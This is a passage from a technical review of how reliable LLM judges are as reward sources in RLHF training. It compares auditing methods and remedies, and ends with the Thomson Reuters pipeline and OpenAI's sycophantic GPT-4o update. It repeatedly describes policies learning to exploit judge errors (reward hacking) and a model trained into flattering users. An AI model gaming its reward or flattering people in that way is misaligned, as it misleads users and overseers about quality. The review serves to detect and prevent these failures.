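The paper's own example shows a flaw in the formula. The judge scores four attempts at a brief, practical tip. A good one gets 8.0, and a long, flashy one that the judge can't assess reliably gets 20.0. The mean is 9.0, so GRPO gives the flashy answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. The new weight shrinks the +1.66 but can't change a sign, so the good answer's advantage stays negative. Leaving the doubtful score out of the mean would fix this, since the other three scores average 5.3.

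The paper's abstract claims less reward hacking and better policies, but its experiments test only the reward model. On the half of the outputs with the narrowest ranges, the model's scores explained 54% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, compared with 36% on a random half. Knowing which scores are doubtful is necessary for reweighting to work, but only a training run can show whether reweighting works.

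*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), is a purely theoretical treatment of the same idea. It treats an output's reward as a range of possible values with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, such as the scores of several reward models, and derives a cautious reward:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln E\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

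A smaller $\beta$ penalizes uncertain outputs more heavily. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so weakening that penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point but also makes the reward more cautious. Three existing rules for combining reward models are special cases. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, a very small one gives the lowest score, and the approximation on the right is the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

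Suppose eight reward models score an output 0.9 and two score it 0.1. The average is 0.74. The exact formula gives a cautious reward of 0.68 at a $\beta$ of 1, 0.26 at 0.1 and 0.18 at 0.05. The approximation gives −0.28 at 0.05, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

If the reward models disagree equally about every poem, the deduction is the same for all of them and cancels out under GRPO. The deduction can therefore protect against an unusual output, but not against a domain where the judges are useless. It might also do harm by lowering the reward of any poem that divides opinion, which would push the policy towards bland poems.

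Reweighting can also backfire. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which verdicts vary most within a group, since these seem the most informative. Late in training, the policy scored 27.0% with a stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for a policy trained without any intervention. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. The researchers suggest that verdicts vary most on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit, so the extra weight speeds up the exploitation.

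### Dropping outputs that divide two judges

Disagreement between judges can decide which outputs to leave out. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judges rate each output from 1 to 5 against a rubric and read the probability that each judge gave to every rating. From these they computed judge $j$'s average rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$ of its ratings. The reward gives more weight to the more certain judge:

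$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

If one judge gives a 4 with full confidence and the other is split evenly between 1 and 3, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.3 instead of the unweighted mean of 3. When the two ratings differ by more than a set threshold, the output gets the mean reward of the rest of the group, so its advantage is zero.

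The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with different judges and tested it on HealthBench:

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
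| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with dropping | 0.364 |

Combining judges without dropping any outputs was worse than using the better judge alone. Dropping contested outputs raised the score by 0.034 to 0.040. GPT-4o-mini was one of the training judges and also gave these scores, but the best method still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

The method is sensitive to its threshold. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no outputs removed, 0.273 when the threshold removed 2% of them, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. The score at 14% is below the untrained model's 0.266. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% of outputs should hurt and removing 5% should help, so much of the variation may be noise between runs. The researchers also chose the medical threshold using some of the final test prompts. On graduate-level science questions,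 where they used separate prompts, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five runs.

Judges make many of the same mistakes, so two of them can agree on a wrong verdict, in which case the rule keeps the output. Liu and colleagues point out that the rule also discards an output when one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses.

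### Withholding rewards

Giving a reward of zero when the judge abstains is a mistake, because the policy learns to avoid outputs on which the judge abstains. Suppose the judge accepts two of four outputs, rejects one and abstains on the last. If the abstention counts as zero, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the last output instead gets the mean reward of the other three, as in the method above, the advantages are about +0.8, +0.8, −1.6 and 0.

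In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested a gate inside the reward. A judge scored each step of an answer on seven qualities. If the scores for logic and factual support both reached 0.5, the step earned a weighted average of all seven. Otherwise, it earned the lower of those two scores, so that good style couldn't make up for a false claim. The total reward also included the format and, with a larger weight, the correctness of the final answer.

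This gated reward did no better than plain GRPO. In a small follow-up on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the policy trained with the gate answered 19 of 100 correctly, compared with 18 for plain GRPO. Removing any one of the seven qualities changed the result by at most one question.

The experiment was a weak test of gating. It used one 3-billion-parameter policy and one random seed, and the main runs had only two outputs per prompt. With two outputs, GRPO gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1 no matter how far apart their rewards are, so most of the detail in the seven scores was lost. The policy also had a reliable reward for the final answer already.

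The same paper reports more success with limiting a judge's power to choose between finished answers. On 30 questions, a judge that could pick freely among four answers was right 10% of the time, while the most common answer was right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 26.7% when the judge could overrule the most common answer only if its own choice appeared word for word in the source documents and the most common one didn't. This rule could also return a newly derived answer, so not all of the gain came from restraining the judge, and 30 questions is a very small sample.

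A hard gate can also discard useful information from a weak verifier. Liao and colleagues (2026) treated the policy's most common answer to each problem as correct and used a verifier with access to tools to assess the votes. Only 25–39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right. Gupta and Joshi report that giving accepted answers extra weight in the vote beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but counting only accepted answers made results worse.

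A verifier's acceptance is still informative when only 30% of the answers it accepts are right, provided that fewer than 30% of all answers are right. But counting only accepted votes can make a wrong answer win. Suppose four of ten outputs give the right answer, three share a wrong one, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. If the verifier accepts one of the four and two of the three that agree, the wrong answer wins by 2 to 1. If accepted votes instead count 1.5 and the others count 1, the right answer wins by 4.5 to 4.

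Gating works well when the check is very strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that accepted the most common answer only if a formal proof confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

None of these trials withheld rewards from an entire domain in response to a low J in an audit, so the downside of doing so is unknown. The policy would get no training in that domain. If a team gates poetry, the model's poems won't improve, even if users care about them, and they may get worse because training in other domains changes the same network. Gupta and Joshi mention a Llama model that fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a general science benchmark after training with noisy rewards on another task.

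The team should therefore keep testing the domains it gates. It could also keep prompts from those domains in the run, set their advantages to zero and leave the KL penalty on, which would hold the policy near its original behaviour there. This takes computing time, because the policy must still generate outputs for those prompts.

### Asking a stronger judge

If a better judge exists but is too slow or expensive to score everything, the team can save it for doubtful cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model that compares two outputs and returns an estimated difference in quality and an uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as a pair becomes less like the model's training examples. Above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which output is better or calls a tie. An output's advantage is its average difference from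 the other outputs in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of outputs, and $d_{ij}$ is the difference between outputs $i$ and $j$ according to whichever judge decided that pair. The method needs no J, but the uncertainty has to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of pairs in which style often misleads the judge. In the middle columns, DeepSeek-R1 decided 44% of the pairs.

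| Domain | Reward model alone | Random pairs to R1 | Uncertain pairs to R1 | R1 on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.1% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 95.7% |
| Code | 54.2% | 69.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 92.0% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random in every domain. The gain was large in mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 was far better than the reward model, and small in safety, where the two were about equally good. A team should therefore also audit the stronger judge in each domain before paying to use it.

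The benefit was smaller in training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four outputs per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot requests, the win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. Sending a random 6% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 lowered the win rate to 26.5%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are within the noise. The number of pairs grows quickly with group size, from 6 for four outputs to 2,016 for the 64 used in the DeepSeekMath runs.

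A team that knows which way its judge errs can use a simpler rule. Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones written in an unexpected format. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV consults a small judge only when the program rejects an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

The medical judge in the introduction has the opposite fault, so a second judge should check the answers it accepts. Suppose half the answers are good and the second judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15. If the two judges err independently, both accept 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 of the good answers and 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 of the bad ones. J rises from 0.40 to 0.66, and the second judge checks only 60% of the answers. If the first judge also accepts every bad answer that the second would accept, the combined FPR is 0.15 and J is 0.57.

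Occasional checks by a trusted judge may not stop a policy from exploiting an error. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their faulty judge with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect judge every tenth step was enough when the error had only stalled learning. When the error had caused collapse, they needed the perfect judge every second step, and even then the policy kept exploiting the error.

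### Buying labels during training

People can take the place of the stronger judge. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), Wang and colleagues trained policies by treating each policy's most common answer as correct, a method that can collapse when the policy becomes confident in wrong answers. They then obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they labelled problems at random. Labels for chosen problems, like other targeted samples, can't also be used as an audit.

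The 20% figure won't carry over to open-ended tasks. In mathematics, a label is the right answer to a problem, so a program can check every output for that problem against it for the rest of the run. A label for a poem applies only to that poem, and the policy writes new poems at every step.

### Dropping criteria at random

The method in *Rubric Dropout* needs no estimate of the judge's reliability. At each training step, it randomly removes a share $f$ of a rubric's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. It uses the same remaining criteria for all outputs to a prompt, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

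If the method keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$, then before normalisation an output's average advantage shrinks by the factor $1-f$, which GRPO's division cancels. Its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between output $i$'s verdict on it and the group's average. An output that beats the others on one heavy criterion gets a noisy signal. One that is slightly better on many criteria gets a steadier signal, so the policy should find broad improvement easier to learn than a single trick. The researchers offer this only as an intuition.

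They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored the policies with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on different benchmarks. The table shows average scores over steps 400 to 600, with the best score at any point in brackets:

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 (31.2) | 29.2 (30.9) | 30.1 (31.5) |
| 8B, science | 50.4 (67.5) | 56.8 (69.4) | 57.4 (69.8) |
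| 4B, medicine | 23.2 (27.9) | 23.9 (28.0) | 26.2 (28.8) |
| 4B, science | 41.6 (63.2) | 47.0 (62.6) | 43.7 (63.4) |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 (19.8) | 18.0 (20.1) | 16.3 (19.8) |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 (50.3) | 36.8 (53.6) | 37.8 (52.3) |

Dropout equalled or improved the late score in every case, but it didn't prevent the decline. The 8B science policy lost 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21 without. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more than dropout did, although finding the peak requires the stronger judge's scores. In medicine, a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout.

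Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one copy leaves the other in place. With 50% dropout, a requirement that appears twice disappears only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

Dropout can't help when the judge gives one overall score. It also doesn't correct a judge that is too generous on every criterion, because the judge is still too generous on the criteria that remain.

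### Choosing a remedy for each domain

| Remedy | What the team needs | Result in trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for error rates | TPR and FPR | El Mansouri and colleagues: gains of 0.1 to 6.7 points with real judges | Magnifies noise when J is small |
| Shrink uncertain rewards | A calibrated range for each score | Pan and colleagues: tested the reward model only | Misses confident mistakes |
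| Favour criteria with varied verdicts | Nothing | POW3R: worse than no intervention | May reward the tricks |
| Drop outputs that divide judges | Judges with different mistakes | Liu and colleagues: 0.364 versus 0.339 in medicine, no clear gain in science | Sensitive to the threshold |
| Gate parts of the reward | A threshold for each part | Zhang and colleagues: no gain | One small test |
| Weight votes instead of filtering them | A verifier better than chance | Liao and colleagues: weighting helped, filtering hurt | Needs answers that can match |
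| Ask a stronger judge | A judge that is better in that domain | Xu and colleagues: 29.8% versus 28.5% for random pairs | Cost, shared mistakes |
| Buy labels | A way to choose problems | Wang and colleagues: targeted labels prevented collapse | Expensive without answer keys |
| Drop criteria at random | A rubric | *Rubric Dropout*: up to 7 points at 8B | Slows the decline without stopping it |

When J is clearly positive, the domain can stay in training, but the judge's rewards may still need correcting. In the introduction's example, the 95% interval for code explanation is about 0.78 to 0.92. The team can use those rewards uncorrected, since correcting them would hardly change anything.

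In medicine the interval is about 0.28 to 0.52, so the signal is real, but the judge accepts 40% of bad answers. Correcting for the error rates would strengthen the signal but leave every exploitable error in place. A stronger judge should check the accepted answers instead, provided it has passed its own medical audit. If the team can't use one, it can multiply the medical advantages by a factor below 1 after normalisation and use rubric dropout. No trial described here shows what that factor should be.

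When the interval for J includes zero, the team should gate the domain. The poetry judge's interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14, and remedies that rely on its verdicts can't add information those verdicts lack. A stronger judge could replace it after passing its own audit, but the results on creative writing suggest that few would pass.

Sometimes the true J is positive but the audit was too small to show it. Gating the domain still loses only a slow and noisy source of learning while the team collects more labels. With a TPR of 0.60, an FPR of 0.44 and half the outputs good, real differences in quality account for only 2.6% of the variance in the advantages. If the larger audit's interval for J excludes zero, the team can move the domain into the group that needs a second opinion, along with medicine.

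Deciding whether to gate an unaudited domain is harder, because gating might discard a good reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, even training on the weaker judge was better than no training. But an unaudited judge could equally be like the poetry judge, and the policy can still learn irrelevant habits from a judge with a J of zero.

Gating is the better default here because an audit takes little effort compared with a training run. At five minutes a label, 100 labels take an expert about eight hours. If the team decides to train before the labels arrive, rubric dropout and a second judge are reasonable precautions, but neither would reveal that the judge's verdicts are worthless. Such an early run should therefore be short, and people should read some of the highest-scoring outputs before it continues.

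## How published training pipelines check their judges

A company that trains a model for its own products may combine dozens of rewards in one run, too many to test each in a controlled trial. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, dealt with this when it trained two open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalism work. Judges supplied about two thirds of the roughly 25 rewards used in reinforcement learning. Programs supplied the rest, for instance by looking up whether a cited case exists. The algorithm computes advantages as GRPO does but has no KL penalty, which would have helped limit the models' drift towards a judge's mistakes.

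The developers distinguish two properties of a judge. A judge is calibrated against subject experts if differences in its scores match differences in quality as the experts see them. This is validity as defined in the introduction, and it has nothing to do with stated confidence. A judge has discriminative reliability if its scores vary more across different outputs to the same prompt than across repeated scorings of one output.

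Only experts can establish the former, and they can't repeat their review every time someone edits a grading prompt. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, 100 labels for each of 16 judged rewards would cost about $67,000. The team could afford one such audit but not ten, given that the final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000. They therefore measured discriminative reliability first and used it to reject bad configurations cheaply.

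### Signal and noise in repeated scores

The screen uses a fixed set of prompts with several outputs each, and the judge scores every output several times under identical settings. A single score for an output consists of the average score the judge would give it over many calls, plus random variation. If the random part is independent of the output, the variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

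Here $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of single scores within a group, $\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}$ is the variance of the outputs' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance from rescoring. Dividing by the last of these and subtracting 1 gives the square of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

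With $N$ outputs and $K$ calls for each, the team estimates the judge's variance by averaging $s_i^2$, the variance of output $i$'s scores. The total variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{K-1}{K}\,s_i^2 + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$$

where $m_i$ is output $i$'s average score and $\bar m$ is the average over the group. This is the spread to expect when each output gets one randomly chosen score out of its $K$, as in training, where the judge scores each output once. The team averages both variances over all the prompts before dividing.

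Suppose two judges score four answers to one prompt three times each:

| Answer | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |

Each set of three scores has a variance of 1, so both judges are equally noisy. Judge X's averages are 8, 6, 6 and 4, which gives a total variance of 0.67 + 2.67 = 3.33. Its squared ratio is 2.33, and its SNR is about 1.5. Judge Y's total variance is 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92, so its squared ratio is −0.08. A negative value means the answers' averages differ by no more than noise would produce, so the sensible estimate is zero.

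An SNR of 1 means that half the variance in the advantages is noise. For Judge X, the noise share is 1/3.33, or 30%. Averaging three calls per answer instead of using one would cut the judge's noise variance to a third, raising the squared SNR to 7 and reducing the noise share to 12.5%.

A consistently biased judge passes this screen. If Judge X prefers longer answers, and A is the longest and D the shortest, its scores and SNR are the same as before, because the ratio counts consistent mistakes as signal. An exploitable error can also raise the ratio. For example, a phrase that reliably earns two extra points increases the spread between answers that contain it and answers that don't. Picking the judge with the highest SNR would therefore be a mistake, and Chen and colleagues use the ratio only to reject judges dominated by noise.

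They found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. This helps avoid wasted runs, but the reward is the judge's own score, which also kept rising in the experiments where policies exploited weak judges. Their description of the screen gives no cut-off and no ratios for individual judges, so another team could copy the method but would have to choose its own cut-off.

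The screen did affect how the team set up its judges. The team tested how many related verdicts a judge could give in one call before its grading became too ambiguous. For simple tasks, the team used small judges, moving to stronger ones when better prompts and rubrics didn't separate the outputs well enough. It used full reasoning only for the hardest verdicts.

### Choosing a reward by what the team can measure

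Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the larger model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, a method called direct preference optimization. Some of the pairs came from a research assistant that plans an investigation, searches databases, condenses the documents it finds and writes a report. Several models continued from the same point in an investigation, and the team chose between their outputs in three ways:

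| Decision | Preferred output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search before answering | One that calls a search tool, over one that answers without searching | A program can check this |
| How to condense documents or write the report | The one with the highest score from a factuality judge, over the one with the lowest | The judge can compare claims with the documents |
| How to plan and continue the research | A stronger model's, over a weaker model's | No reliable automatic measure exists |

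The program checks for only one fault, but it is hard to fool. Every model the team tested sometimes answered without searching, and a typical answer of this kind contained seven invented web addresses. The program can't distinguish a good search from a pointless one, and the developers don't use it to rank finished reports.

For the factuality judge, the team discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether 0.10 is enough depends on the judge's noise. If five outputs are equally factual and the judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 0.12 on average, and more than half of such groups would pass the cut because of noise alone. With a standard deviation of 0.02, very few would. The median gap among the pairs for condensing documents was 0.14, not far above the cut, so a rescoring test would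 be especially useful for them.

Using the stronger model's output still depends on a judge, because the team determined which models were stronger from their results on its own research benchmark, most of which GPT-4.1 graded. The method relies on an average over many reports instead of a verdict on each plan. As with the automatic proof grader, averages are usually more trustworthy than single verdicts, but the stronger model may still write the worse plan in a particular case.

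The same logic shaped the rewards for reinforcement learning. Judges graded answers to everyday legal questions on four to six criteria, each from 1 to 7. The criteria covered the quality of the reasoning, not whether the answer was correct, because a judge that can't look anything up can't reliably verify the law. Other rewards covered correctness, using judges or programs that could consult documents.

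The team combines the scores for each criterion with a geometric mean, so that one serious weakness counts for more. Marks of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. If the judge gives the 1 by mistake, that error also lowers the combined score more than it would with an ordinary average.

For a different set of training pairs, the team always chose a judge from a different model family than the models that wrote the answers, to avoid favouritism. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead had the policy grade its own outputs on hard-to-verify tasks.

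Thomson's developers also describe a form of reweighting, but they use it when verdicts are missing, not when they are unreliable. When a judge call fails, they give the output the average of the group's available rewards. This shrinks the standard deviation and magnifies the other outputs' advantages. With rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best output has an advantage of 1.22, but filling in 0.6 for a fourth output raises it to 1.41. The developers therefore scale down the advantages of groups with filled-in rewards, and they leave out any output for which every reward failed.

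### Agreement with experts and results by domain

The evidence that these judges agree with experts is uneven, because the developers checked some of them much more thoroughly than others:

| Judge | What Chen and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Rewards for open-ended tasks | Rubrics by experts and the signal-to-noise screen; no agreement figure for each reward in the account of their design |
| Evaluation of legal answers against a reference | Correlation of 0.78 with four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge giving one overall score |
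| Evaluation of research reports | Calibrated against experts, who also helped set the weights of the qualities using 72 reports |
| Safety evaluation | No comparison with human labels |
| Reward models choosing among finished answers | Weak correlation with quality; recovered about 15% of the gap between an average answer and the best one |

The most impressive figure, 0.78, is for an evaluation judge that extracts criteria from an expert's answer to each question. The developers cite this work as partly supporting their rewards, but a different judge with different instructions may agree with experts much less. The last row gives reason to worry about this, because a reward has to choose among answers to the same prompt. The developers also disclose that in the safety evaluation, GLM-5.2 wrote most of the prompts, graded all the answers and was one of the five models tested.

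A team would want to know whether the rewards improved what they were meant to improve. Chen and colleagues mostly compare Thomson's research reports with those of an intermediate model, which they had already retrained to change its values. Comparing Thomson with the original Qwen models gives a less flattering picture. These scores come from the research benchmark, with 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 journalism questions:

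| Quality and domain | Larger model, original → trained | Smaller model, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, legal | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.87 |
| Factuality, tax | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.68 → 0.89 |
| Factuality, journalism | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| Completeness, legal | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Completeness, tax | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Completeness, journalism | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.57 |

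The larger model's reports became more complete in every domain, but their factuality didn't improve, and the small declines may well be noise. The smaller model's reports became more factual. Only the smaller model received the factuality reward in the last stage of reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the reward having worked, although the two models differed in other ways too. The relevance of the smaller model's legal reports fell from 0.99 to 0.86, which an average over domains would partly hide.

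Human experts were more positive. In a blind comparison, 35 attorney editors wrote their own questions. They preferred the larger Thomson system to each of five competing systems in 54–64% of legal cases and preferred the competitor in 26–33%. They rated its legal answers more complete and useful, but about equally sound.

This can't show that checking the judges helped, because Thomson could search legal databases that its competitors couldn't. When the team removed the legal tools, experts preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%. A direct test would be a second run with unscreened judges, but the developers don't describe one. They also built the model, designed its rewards and ran most of the evaluations, so an independent audit of even a few rewards would be very useful.

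### An audit before and after training

A smaller study gives an example of a direct check of a reward judge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, published in May 2026, Yang, Zang and colleagues used GRPO to train models to recall facts without reasoning first. Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The same judge scored the final tests, so an error that the policy learned to exploit would have inflated both the rewards and the test scores.

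To test for this, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 200 outputs, 25 for each combination of training stage (before or after), dataset (Natural Questions or TriviaQA) and model family (Qwen or Llama).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 45 of 56 | 59 of 64 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 0 of 44 | 0 of 36 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 95% |
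| TPR | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| J | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Agreement between the judge and people rose after training, whereas reward hacking should have lowered it. Neither the judge nor any of the five others in the comparison accepted an output that people rejected. Yang and colleagues describe this as a false positive rate of exactly 0% across 200 samples, but only the 80 outputs that people rejected could have revealed a false acceptance. Only 36 of those were produced after training, when any trick the model had learned to fool the judge would show up.

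If the true FPR after training were 8%, a sample of 36 bad outputs would contain no false acceptances about 5% of the time. The audit therefore rules out rates much above 8%, which is good evidence against widespread hacking. The evidence is far weaker for a single combination of dataset and model, because each has about nine bad outputs on average after training, and zero errors in nine are compatible with an FPR of up to 28%.

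The judge's false positive rate (FPR) affects how much of the measured improvement is real. According to the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. About two thirds of its answers were still wrong, so an FPR of 8% would add roughly 5 points to its measured score, leaving most of the 12.7-point gain. An FPR of 28% could account for the whole gain, and the nine or so outputs from that one combination are too few to rule this out on their own.

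The false rejections affect the result too. The judge wrongly rejected 11 good answers before training and only 5 after. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to assess. If the TPR really did rise from 0.80 to 0.92, part of the measured improvement came from answers that the judge recognised more easily. Dividing the two accuracies by these rates gives 26.7% and 37.0%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 12.7. (This uses TPRs pooled over both datasets and both model families, so it is only a rough correction.)

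A better version of this audit would sample answers by the judge's verdict and concentrate on those the judge accepted after training. Short factual answers with a known reference are also among the easiest outputs to judge, so the result doesn't carry over to legal drafting or fiction.

### The GPT-4o update

A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a reward passes the wrong checks. OpenAI released the update on April 25, and it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

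The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a thumbs-down usually indicates a problem, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Although the new signal came from people rather than a judge model, it needed the same kind of validation, because a user's approval may be a fair guide to whether code works but a poor guide to whether advice about a family quarrel is wise.

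Auditing each reward separately could miss this problem, because the problem depends on the rewards' relative weights. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.98 to 0.94, although neither reward has changed. Auditors should therefore also compare experts' preferences with the combined reward, and repeat this whenever the weights change.

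OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the offline evaluations didn't catch the problem, and testers looked at tone and style without explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after positive results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one.

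Those A/B tests were a weak check on this reward. Users who like flattery tend to give a thumbs-up during training and to prefer the new version in a test, so flattery can improve both results. An evaluator that shares the training judge's mistakes has the same problem. The testers' unease was the more independent evidence, and a few experts might have confirmed it by reading the best-rated conversations for sycophancy.

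In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts and to build more guardrails for honesty. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the company's later, fuller account but considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far, since the ratings contain information, but a reward built on them needs checks that don't rely on users' approval.

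The failure became public because users of a very popular product noticed it within days. Users would be much less likely to notice if a judge made medical answers slightly less accurate or stories slightly more alike. Developers also choose which of their internal checks to publish. Public incidents and technical reports can therefore show how a check works or fails, but not how often training relies on an unreliable judge.
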